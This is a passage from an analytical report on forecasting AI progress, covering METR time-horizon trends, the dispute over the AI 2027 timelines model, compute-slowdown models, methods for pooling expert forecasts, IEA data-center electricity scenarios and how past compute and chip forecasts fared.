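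These errors would have little effect on forecast dates if they changed every model's horizon by the same proportion. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so if every model's horizon were really half as long as measured, a forecast milestone would arrive only about seven months later. But several of the corrections reduce recent horizons more than old ones, which would also lower the growth rate.

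### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project published a timelines model with its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. The model forecast the arrival of "superhuman coders", AI systems that can do any programming task at a leading AI company faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. One version started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months. In roughly 40% of the simulations, growth was *superexponential*, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The time for infinitely many doublings is then

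4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. This would happen after 90 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and after 30 months if each took 15% less time. The original model used a fixed value for this percentage, so randomly sampling the other inputs could not have revealed how much it mattered.

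*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, describes a test in which a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035. The starting horizon should matter enormously, so its small effect on the most likely date is a good reason to suspect the equations.

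Titotal also fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With other curves and plausible reasons for ignoring some of the data, titotal could put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never.

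*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, by the model's creators, agrees that many curves fit the data but defends superexponential growth on other grounds. It argues that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a constant rate can never reach. It also argues that very long tasks draw mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that learns to manage a one-year project has learned most of what it needs for a two-year one. On the 15 nanoseconds, it replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time. This amounts to saying that the two inputs are correlated, and that changing only one produces a combination nobody believes in.

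Titotal also led the model's creators to a bug in how it represented AI's contribution to research. In the model, AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these two factors, 3.06, but the creators had meant to use the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, which is 0.87 and gives a factor of 1.87. Fixing this delayed the median arrival date by nine months, although neither input had changed. All the corrections together, including some from another critic, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

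Titotal was right that the data were not enough to determine which curve to use. The argument from infinite horizons is a reasonable case for growth speeding up eventually, but it can't be used to predict when. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, guessed that the speedup would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and by his own estimates the model's curve speeds up too early.

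A single parameter, d, can represent part of the disagreement about the form of the growth curve. Each doubling of the time horizon requires effective compute to grow by d times as many orders of magnitude as the previous doubling did. Growth is exponential if d is 1, superexponential if d is below 1, and slower than exponential if d is above 1. A simulation can sample d like any other input. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) observes that changing d alone can move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder between 2028 and 2050. But d covers only one family of curves, which does not include titotal's second curve.

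### What a compute slowdown would do to capabilities

Expected capability affects how much investors will spend on compute, so forecasters also need to know how much capability would suffer if compute slowed down. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to answer this. Let Y be the 50% time horizon, C training compute, E the compute used for experiments, and A the quality of algorithms. Their two equations are

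Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

In the first, the function F converts effective compute, A × C, into a time horizon. In the second, researchers' experiments improve algorithms, and the positive parameter β represents how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1%. Differentiating the logarithm of the first equation gives

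growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A).

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If the top of this fraction grows faster than the bottom, A speeds up until the bottom catches up. In the long run both grow equally fast, so

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, so C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

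growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute.

Both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant, which means F is a power law. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon. The paper's estimates of 0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β imply that the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. This is close to OpenAI's historical record, in which the two grew at nearly the same rate.

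To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If the power law holds, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. They estimated most horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark.

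The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same data instead of giving larger models more. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The check covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

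The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone comes later on the trend, so more of the growth needed to reach it happens at the slower rate. For example, if growth after 2028 were a third as fast, a milestone due in 2029 would slip by two years and one due in 2030 by four.

The delays depend on several assumptions, including that AI cannot speed up its own development enough to make up for scarce compute. The second equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They estimate that if compute growth fell from 3.3-fold a year to half that rate on a logarithmic scale, total research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to cancel the effect. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, so people alone could not provide that growth, but AI agents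 might.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research was likely responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it.

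The power law may not hold either. A curve with diminishing returns fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and under that curve the delay in reaching a one-week horizon would be seven years instead of two. But if the AI Futures Project is right that each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller percentage increase in effective compute than the last, the delays would be shorter than in the main forecast.

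Recent growth is also hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. METR noted in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, a doubling time of 3.5 months. Under the model, compute would have to grow about 11-fold a year for horizons to double twice as fast as before, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in 2025. Measurement error and other developers' models could explain part of the gap, but better training methods probably also contributed.

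The spending plan is the easiest assumption to update. OpenAI has revised it upward since the study, which should shorten the delays by an amount that depends on the timing of the extra spending. If compute grows 1.6-fold a year during the slow period, having 50% more compute in every year of that period would bring later milestones forward by about ten months. One extra year of growth at the old 3.3-fold rate would bring them forward by about a year and a half. Whitfill and colleagues provide a web tool that converts any compute projection into projected horizons, so forecasters can test their own spending assumptions.

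### Benchmark tasks and real work

A correct forecast of METR's time horizon could still be a poor forecast of useful work. Naam compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal tasks. At 80% reliability, the internal horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

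Some of this gap was expected. METR times skilled professionals who are new to the task, and specialists who know the work may be up to ten times as fast. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolated from Epoch AI's general capability index, with the horizon doubling for every five points, so a five-point error would halve or double the gap.

A constant gap would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or roughly three years at a doubling time of seven months. A widening gap would be more serious, because the benchmark trend would then overstate the growth rate. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend predicts. This evidence is important, but it covers one company for a few months, and staff may give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

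METR makes several of the same points about its own measure. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, so a 50% horizon of several hours does not mean people can delegate tasks of that length. METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths to measure a 99% horizon.

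METR thinks its data are good enough to estimate the long-run growth rate but provide little evidence about horizons of months or years. Its tasks all take 30 hours or less and are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. The one-month horizon that Whitfill and colleagues forecast is about 167 working hours, more than five times the length of the longest task.

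## Representing disagreement about assumptions

Sensitivity analysis can show which assumption matters most, but experts may still disagree about what value it should take. Suppose an optimist expects AI compute to grow threefold a year for four years, an 81-fold increase, while a sceptic expects 1.5-fold a year, about a fivefold increase. A forecaster who finds them equally convincing can average their views in several ways.

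| Quantity averaged | Average | Increase after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth factors | 2.25 | 26-fold |
| Logarithms of the growth factors | equivalent to a factor of 2.12 | 20-fold |
| Four-year increases | 43 | 43-fold |

The results differ by a factor of two, and neither the optimist nor the sceptic expects any of them. If the two views are equally likely, 43 is the correct expected value, and it suits someone whose costs or profits are proportional to compute. But it poorly describes what will probably happen. The annual growth rate it implies also moves towards the optimist's forecast as the horizon lengthens, from 2.6-fold over four years to 2.8-fold over ten, because the sceptic's outcome becomes so small in comparison that it adds almost nothing to the average.

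### Linear and logarithmic pools

Forecasters can avoid this problem by combining probability distributions instead of single numbers. Suppose the optimist and the sceptic each give a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on their own forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each is then 90% sure the outcome will be within a factor of 2.3 of that forecast.

A *linear pool* is the weighted average of the distributions:

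p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + …,

where the weights w add up to 1. A *logarithmic pool* multiplies the distributions, after raising each to the power of its weight:

p(x) = c × p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × …,

where the constant c makes the total probability 1.

With equal weights, the linear pool has one peak near 5 and another near 81. The logarithmic pool has a single peak at 20 and a 90% interval from 9 to 46. Yet the optimist and the sceptic each gave that range only a 13% chance.

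In a linear pool, the probability of any event is the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities. If a forecaster with a weight of one half gives a 10% chance of a collapse in chip sales, the pool gives at least 5%. In a logarithmic pool, an event has zero probability if any forecaster calls it impossible, whatever the others think. Logarithmic pools also give confident forecasters more influence. If the optimist halved their standard deviation to 0.25, the centre of the logarithmic pool would move from 20 to 46 with no change in the weights.

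An advantage of the logarithmic pool is that when new data arrive, statisticians get the same result whether they update each forecaster's distribution before pooling or pool first and then update. With a linear pool, the results match only if they also shift the weights towards the forecasters who predicted the data better.

Both pools can understate how confident a forecast should be when forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two people start from even odds that a power shortage will slow construction, and each reaches 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, after studying different regions. Either pool would give 80%, but if their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%.

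The choice between a linear and a logarithmic pool should depend on the kind of dispute. If analysts have made noisy estimates of the same quantity, such as last year's chip sales, the truth probably lies somewhere between them, and a logarithmic pool is reasonable. If they disagree about whether investors will keep paying, compute could plausibly grow as either side predicts, so a linear pool is better.

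The median of a linear pool can be unstable, however. When the two peaks are far apart, little probability lies between them, so a small change in the weights can move the median a long way.

| Weight on the optimist | Median increase | Mean increase |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10-fold | 44-fold |
| 50% | 20-fold | 49-fold |
| 55% | 42-fold | 53-fold |

The mean at equal weights is above 43 because a bell curve on a logarithmic scale has a long upper tail. Nobody can defend a weight of 55% against one of 45%, so a median of 20 would be close to meaningless here. If each forecaster had a standard deviation of 1.4 instead of 0.5, the curves would overlap and the same change in weights would move the median only from 17 to 25. A forecaster who publishes a median should therefore shift the weights by five or ten percentage points and check how far the median moves.

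### Setting the weights

*Equal weights* are the usual starting point. Economists have often found that a simple average of forecasts does as well as a weighted one. Past accuracy is a noisy guide to skill when the record is short. If two equally skilled forecasters each make ten independent forecasts, there is a 29% chance that one will have more than twice the other's average squared error, and weights based on those errors would reflect luck.

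Roger Cooke's *classical model* (*Experts in Uncertainty*, 1991) bases each expert's weight on a test. The expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for quantities in their field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a score for how narrow their ranges are, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

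The scoring penalizes missed answers heavily. On ten questions, an expert scores 0.55 if their 90% ranges contain every answer and half the answers fall on each side of their medians. An expert who misses three answers on the low side and two on the high side scores about 0.014. If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the first gets about 40 times the weight of the second.

Researchers disagree about whether weighting experts by their performance on test questions improves forecasts. In 2008, Robert Clemen repeatedly left out one test question, computed the weights from the rest and checked the combined forecast on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong, just when the combined forecast has to answer it. In 2017, he and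 Abigail Colson split the test questions into larger groups and found that performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. That is considerable support, although it comes partly from Cooke, who invented the method. These results also cover only test questions, and an expert who knows last year's chip sales well may be no better than others at forecasting 2030.

*Bayesian model averaging* applies to competing models instead of people. Each model's weight is proportional to

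prior weight × probability that the model gave to the data.

*Stacking* chooses the weights that would have given the combined forecast the best score on data the models had not yet seen. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the models gave to each observation, stacking with the logarithmic score maximizes the sum of

ln(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂)

over all observations.

Bayesian model averaging and stacking can give very different weights when each model is right in some years. Suppose that compute tripled in six of the last ten years and grew 1.5-fold in the other four. The optimist's model predicts tripling every year and the sceptic's predicts 1.5-fold growth, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. Starting from equal weights, Bayesian model averaging favours the optimist's model by more than 160,000 to 1, because it assumes that one of the two models produced all ten years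 of data. Stacking gives the optimist's model a weight of about 60%, the share of years in which it was right.

### Why AI forecasts are hard to weight

All of these methods except equal weighting need a track record, and AI forecasters hardly have one. Epoch AI's chip sales data contain three yearly growth factors. By the end of 2026, a researcher who has published a four-year forecast every year since 2022 will have only one whose four years are over, and the next will cover three of the same years. Quarterly forecasts would supply more results, but skill at predicting next quarter's sales may have little to do with judging when investors will lose patience.

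Many AI forecasts also share sources. Kumar and Manning's count of large models relied on the same database as Epoch AI's count. To choose the inputs for its scenarios, Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff to forecast investment and the number of models near the frontier, then picked paths that roughly matched the average. Forecasts from colleagues who read the same data are not independent. If ten forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, their average is only as good as that of 1.4 independent forecasters.

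Equal weighting is also flawed because its result depends on which forecasters are included. If three analysts extrapolate Epoch's trend and a fourth models financing, the trend gets 75% of the weight. It is better to group forecasts that share a method or dataset, weight the groups, and divide each group's weight among its members.

Finally, the correct model may not be in the set. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, Bayesian model averaging will eventually put nearly all the weight on the model in which compute triples, because 2.5 is closer to 3 than to 1.5 on a logarithmic scale. Stacking doesn't assume that any model is right, but it can only combine the models in the set. Neither method would give any weight to a pause on data-center permits in Texas unless a model included one.

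For AI compute, giving each group equal weight seems the most defensible default. Forecasters who use unequal weights should cite their evidence, and differences as small as 60% versus 55% can be ignored.

### Working without a single distribution

Some decision analysts think forecasters who disagree this much should not produce a single distribution. They argue that a precise probability implies knowledge that nobody has, and that people who can't agree on weights may still agree on what to do.

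A modest version of this idea uses *imprecise probabilities*, which are ranges. Suppose the parties agree only that the optimist's weight should be between 30% and 70%. With the curves above, the chance that compute grows more than 40-fold is then between 28% and 64%. A planner can discard any option that is worse than another for every weight in that range. If several options remain, the planner needs something besides the probabilities to choose between them.

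Others publish *scenarios* without probabilities. Scenarios help people think about combinations of events, and an official body can publish one without endorsing it. But readers need some idea of how seriously to take each scenario, and they guess if the publisher doesn't tell them.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation proposed another approach, *robust decision making*, which starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts simulate the plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions. For each combination, they calculate the plan's *regret*, which is how much worse it does than the best available plan for that combination. They then use a search algorithm to find a short description of the cases with high regret, such as "demand is high and electrical transformers take more than three years to arrive".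 The planners revise the plan to deal with those conditions and repeat the test.

The method makes good use of models that nobody trusts to predict, and its results are concrete enough for people to argue about. But analysts must use judgement to choose the ranges of the assumptions, the list of plans and the definition of failure. Success in 80% of the simulated futures is not an 80% probability of success, though analysts may be tempted to report it that way. That figure depends on the ranges they choose, so extending the range for transformer deliveries from four years to six would produce more failures.

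The standard objection to withholding probabilities is that decisions imply them anyway. Someone who refuses to say how likely high demand is must still decide whether to build a power line, and building it makes sense only if high demand is likely enough.

### A grid planner's choice

Grid planners often have to commit money before they know how much power data centers will need. A data center can open in two to three years, but the power system takes longer to plan and build, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Energy demand from AI*. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, also from the IEA, adds that data centers fill up with servers gradually and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first.

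Suppose a planner could either spend $12 billion now on enough capacity for high demand or build in stages, starting with a small first stage for $5 billion. If demand turns out to be high, the second stage would cost $9 billion and the delay would cost customers another $3 billion. Under the staged plan, the planner could also spend an extra $1 billion now on land, permits and transformer orders. The second stage would then cost $8 billion and the delay only $1 billion.

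| Plan | Cost if demand is high | Cost if demand is low |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Build in stages | $17 billion | $5 billion |
| Build in stages, with early orders | $15 billion | $6 billion |

We first compare only the plans without early orders. If high demand has probability p, building in stages costs 17p + 5(1 − p) on average, which is less than the 12 it costs to build everything now when p is below 58%. A planner who wants the lowest average cost and builds everything now is therefore acting as if p were above 58%, even if they refuse to state a probability.

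Early orders make the disagreement much less important. With them, the staged plan is the cheapest of the three whenever p is between one third and two thirds, so people who disagree about whether p is 40% or 60% can still agree on the plan.

The planner might have aims other than the lowest average cost. A planner who wants to limit the largest regret would choose stages with early orders, where it is $3 billion, compared with $5 billion for plain stages and $7 billion for building now. Suppose instead that p could be anywhere from 30% to 70% and the planner wants the lowest average cost in the worst case. This planner would narrowly prefer to build now, which costs $12 billion across that range, because stages with early orders could cost up to $12.3 billion on average. A planner who rejects probabilities must still choose a rule, and that rule can determine which plan is chosen, just as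 a probability weight would.

A robust-decision analysis would also vary the cost of the delay. If the delay cost $4 billion with early orders, rather than $1 billion, building now would be cheaper once p exceeded 50%. The staged plan therefore does worst when demand is high and delays are expensive, so the planner should look for ways to shorten the delay. The IEA suggests connecting data centers sooner if they accept a supply that is not fully guaranteed.

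The objection about implied weights is correct, but the planner needs to know only whether the probability of high demand is above or below the break-even point. It is easier to argue about whether that probability exceeds two in three than about its exact value, so it makes sense to calculate the break-even point before anyone spends months on the forecast.

### The IEA's four cases

The IEA's projections of data center electricity use are among the most widely quoted scenarios in this field. Its 2025 report estimated that data centers used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and projected future use from that starting point in a Base Case and three alternatives.

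| Case | Main assumptions | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | AI adoption grows faster, supply chains are more resilient, and data centers are more flexible about where and how they run | about 1,250 TWh | over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Server shipments follow industry projections, allowing for demand and supply limits | 945 TWh | about 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Demand for digital services is the same as in the Base Case, but software, hardware and buildings become more efficient | about 800 TWh | about 970 TWh |
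| Headwinds | AI adoption is slower, and local bottlenecks and tight supply delay construction | about 700 TWh | about 700 TWh |

Three of the 2030 figures are approximations. The Lift-Off figure follows from *AI*, a Carbon Brief article in which Gabbatiss (2025) writes that the increase would be 8% of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030 in the Base Case and about 12% in the faster case. The High Efficiency figure assumes that the 15% saving the IEA describes has been reached by 2030, and the Headwinds figure assumes that that scenario's plateau near 700 TWh has begun by then.

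Electricity consumption in the highest case is about 1.8 times that in the lowest in 2030 and about 2.5 times in 2035. From 2024 to 2030, it grows by about 9% a year in Headwinds, 15% in the Base Case and 20% in Lift-Off. These rates are far below the growth of AI compute, partly because chips do more work per watt each year and partly because the total includes ordinary data centers that have little to do with AI. In the Base Case, electricity use by servers with AI chips and similar accelerators grows 30% a year.

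A scenario should be internally consistent, and the High Efficiency Case may not be. It keeps demand for digital services at the Base Case level while making them cheaper to run, even though lower prices would attract more use.

The IEA gives no probabilities for the four cases, and a reader who weights them equally will get a forecast that depends on which cases the IEA chose to publish. The equal-weight average for 2035 is about 1,150 TWh, close to the Base Case, only because one alternative is far above the Base Case and two are below it. A second optimistic case would have raised the average without any new evidence about AI.

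#### How a base case becomes a prediction

Many readers simply quote the Base Case. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) stated that consumption "will reach about 945" TWh. The IEA's wording encourages this. In a summary of the 2025 report, the IEA wrote that the United States "is set to consume" more electricity for data centers by 2030 than for making all energy-intensive goods, including steel, aluminium and cement. *The IEA Weighs in*, by a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, calls the cases "forecasts".

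It is reasonable to read the Base Case as the IEA's best guess, since the agency calls it a central projection, but dropping the other cases is a mistake when they would change the conclusion. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) projected that the six largest cloud operators would use 239 to 295 TWh in 2030. The study checked this range against the Base Case figure of 945 TWh. It assumed that large cloud sites would account for 70% of that total and the six companies for 40% of the cloud share, which gives 265 TWh, and concluded that its range agreed well with independent forecasts. But the same calculation gives about 196 TWh from the Headwinds Case and 350 TWh from Lift-Off, both outside the study's range. The check therefore shows agreement with only one of the IEA's four cases, which is much weaker support than the study claimed.

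*Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) handles the same material better. It keeps all four cases and combines each with nine climate-policy pathways, making 36 scenarios, so readers can separate the effect of data-center growth from the effect of climate policy. They still have to decide which scenarios to take seriously.

In its 2026 update, the IEA raised its Base Case for 2030 from 945 to 950 TWh. *The IEA Weighs in* describes the only significant revision as a lower Lift-Off Case in the near term, because of physical limits on construction. The IEA said bottlenecks were "reducing the likelihood of more aggressive near-term scenarios", but it assigns no probabilities to its cases. It would be more useful to say whether, for example, the chance of reaching Lift-Off had fallen from 20% to 10% or from 5% to 4%.

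The four cases also don't cover the full range of what informed people expect. The IEA reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025, and it now projects that this use will triple from 2025 to 2030, growing about 25% a year. At the 2025 rate, it would grow 7.6-fold over those five years. The IEA has good reasons to expect a slowdown, including a shortage of memory chips that it thinks will last at least until the end of 2027. But the Base Case assumes half the growth rate that someone extrapolating from 2025 would expect.

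The IEA's Base Case has US data center consumption rising by 240 TWh, or 130%, to about 425 TWh in 2030, and other forecasters are well above that. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) used EPRI's scenarios to derive low and high figures of 295 and 612 TWh for computing equipment alone, before cooling and other overheads. Rystad Energy forecasts 177 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2029, which would use about 1,550 TWh a year if every site ran at full load. The sites would have to run at 27% of capacity on average to match the IEA's Base Case. Half-empty buildings and different definitions of capacity probably explain some of the gap, but a planner should not assume the IEA's range covers Rystad's forecast without checking.

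Gabbatiss notes that the IEA reviewed hundreds of estimates and found that even those for past consumption differed widely, partly because analysts define data centers differently. Independent experts have judged some estimates less credible, including one from the Gas Exporting Countries Forum, whose members sell the gas it expects data centers to need. A range drawn from every published number would therefore be too wide, so the forecaster has to decide which sources to leave out. Leaving a source out gives it a weight of zero, which needs the same justification as any other weight.

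### Conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* states what would happen under a given assumption without saying how likely the assumption is. Conditional forecasts can show that people disagree about less than they think. Suppose the optimist and the sceptic both expect computing power per dollar to grow 1.5-fold a year. The optimist expects spending on chips to double every year, so that the computing power added each year is three times what was added the year before, while the sceptic expects spending to stay level. Both would accept every row of this table, even though they disagree about spending.

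| If spending on chips grows each year by | Additions after four years, multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 30% | 14 |
| 70% | 42 |
| 100% | 81 |

They disagree only about which row applies. The companies' next spending plans will provide evidence on this much sooner than the fourth year's chip count will. A reader with other views can assign a probability to each row and take the weighted average. For example, probabilities of 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% give an expected increase of about 24-fold.

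A condition such as "if spending grows 70%" could mean that a forecaster observes this growth or that a government subsidy causes it. Observed growth might only reflect higher chip prices, and a subsidy could raise prices if factories were already at full capacity. The forecaster should therefore specify what happens to prices, or at least what else they are holding constant.

Epoch AI forecasts the number of large models separately for each scenario. A scenario combines assumptions about investment, the total number of models and the number near the frontier, and the 80% intervals are conditional on those assumptions.

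The outer scenarios, which Epoch calls "plausible extremes", are easy to misread as the ends of a probability interval. If each of the three inputs had a 10% chance of being as low as in the conservative scenario, the chance of all three being that low would be 0.1% for independent inputs and up to 10% for inputs that moved together. The bundles also leave out mixed cases, such as very large budgets at only two or three companies, which readers need Epoch's interactive tool to examine.

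### What to publish

Readers can substitute their own assumptions only if the forecaster publishes the formula or code, the value and range of every input, and the correlations between inputs. Epoch AI's 2022 projection, for example, came with a notebook in which readers could change the weights on its three views of when growth would slow. For a simple model, a table of results for each combination of the two or three most important inputs may be more useful than code, because busy readers are more likely to use it.

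Forecasters also need to define precisely what they are counting. Epoch counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one, so its report treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which was built on it, as a single model. Epoch warns that some regulations may count them separately. A regulator who missed this difference could hire too few staff even if Epoch's forecast were accurate.

Analysts need to explain why they chose a scenario as well as name it. EPRI's low and high scenarios differ by a factor of two, so an estimate of data centers' water use based on the high one will be at least twice as large. *Estimating data center water use* adds that the gap could be fivefold across the wider literature, and asks analysts to disclose and justify the figure they used. Otherwise, readers may attribute a difference between two studies to cooling systems when it comes entirely from the electricity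 forecast.

Anyone who combines several people's forecasts should also publish each person's distribution and note which forecasters relied on the same data. Readers can't recover an optimist's and a sceptic's forecasts from the combined median, but with the individual distributions they can apply any weights or pooling method.

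## How past forecasts fared, and how to revise them

Once forecasters publish their numbers and assumptions, anyone can compare them with what happened. Few AI forecasts are old enough to check this way, but some have already missed by a wide enough margin to learn from.

### Scoring a forecast

The *log error* of a forecast is

e = ln(forecast / outcome).

Log errors treat overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. A forecast of twice the outcome has a log error of +0.69, and a forecast of half the outcome has −0.69. The percentage errors are 100% and 50%, so scoring by percentages favours people who guess low. Percentage errors also depend on whether the gap is divided by the forecast or by the outcome. In January 2024, one model forecast world semiconductor sales of $718 billion for 2025, and actual sales were $795.6 billion. *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* (Bajarin,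 2026) calls the forecast 10.8% low, which is the gap divided by the forecast. Divided by the outcome, the gap is 9.8%, and the log error is −0.10.

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals. It should be about 90% for 90% intervals, but a short record is weak evidence of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 7% chance of missing three or more out of ten. A forecaster can also easily game coverage by giving nine very wide intervals and one very narrow one, which will usually produce exactly 90%.

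A *proper scoring rule* removes the incentive to cheat, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. One such rule for a 95% interval is

score = width + 40 × distance by which the outcome falls outside,

where a lower score is better. Moving the upper end outwards by a small amount adds that amount to the width, and saves 40 times as much if the outcome lies beyond it. The move pays only if the chance of such an outcome is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is exactly the probability that a 95% interval should leave above its upper end.

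### Forecasts that were too low

Epoch AI's 2022 projection, which extended the training-compute trend to an uncertain reversion date, gave a median of 10^25.90 FLOP for the largest run of 2025 and an interval from 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 6.3 times the median and 3.6 times the upper bound. If we treat the interval as a 95% one, its interval score (the width plus 40 times the miss, in orders of magnitude, where lower is better) is 0.81 + 40 × 0.56, or about 23. An interval from 10^25 to 10^27 would have scored 2, despite being two and a half times as wide.

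The projected growth rate was nevertheless about right. If "2025" means the start of the year, doubling every six months brings the projection to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July, when xAI released Grok 4, or a third of the estimate for that model. The same path gives about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, which is also a third of the estimate for that model. The projection was therefore too low by about the same factor on both dates. It probably started too low because Epoch fitted its line to milestone models in general, and the largest models lie above such a line. The interval was too narrow because the simulation left out the scatter of individual models around the trend.

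The projection for 2030 cannot be checked yet. Training compute would have to grow only 2.7-fold a year from Grok 4 to reach the projection's median, but fivefold annual growth would take it to more than twice the upper bound.

Forecasts of the chip market were also too low. Bajarin, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, reviewed forecasts from 2022 to 2024. One from June 2023 predicted sales of AI computing chips of $43 billion that year and $125 billion in 2027, or growth of 31% a year. At that rate, sales would have been $73 billion in 2025. By Epoch's count, buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, 2.7 times as much, though the forecast and Epoch's count may not cover exactly the same chips.

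The old forecast looks worse in Bajarin's own comparison. His firm's model now puts the 2027 market at $720 billion, 5.8 times the old figure (another passage gives $770 billion). But 2027 hasn't happened yet, and as Bajarin writes, "only an outcome proves the old forecast wrong."

The early forecasters seem to have gone wrong mainly in what they counted. In March 2023, one of them expected 40 to 60 large-model projects over the next one to two years, adding $10 billion to $15 billion in chip sales, or about $250 million per project. This is a sensible way to estimate demand for training, but it leaves out the chips developers would need to serve customers afterwards.

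Another forecaster misjudged when a bottleneck would end. Their August 2023 forecast put capacity for CoWoS, the packaging process that joins AI processors to their memory, at 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025, with little risk of a shortage after 2024. By January 2025, a later forecast had TSMC alone passing 80,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. Yet in July 2026 TSMC still described packaging as tight enough to limit its customers' growth. Capacity remained short even though it grew far more than expected, because demand grew too.

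### The trend that was about to become unaffordable

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University argued that the 3.4-month doubling time found by Amodei and Hernandez would soon become too expensive to sustain. Epoch's 2022 projection cites them and Carey, who had made a similar argument.

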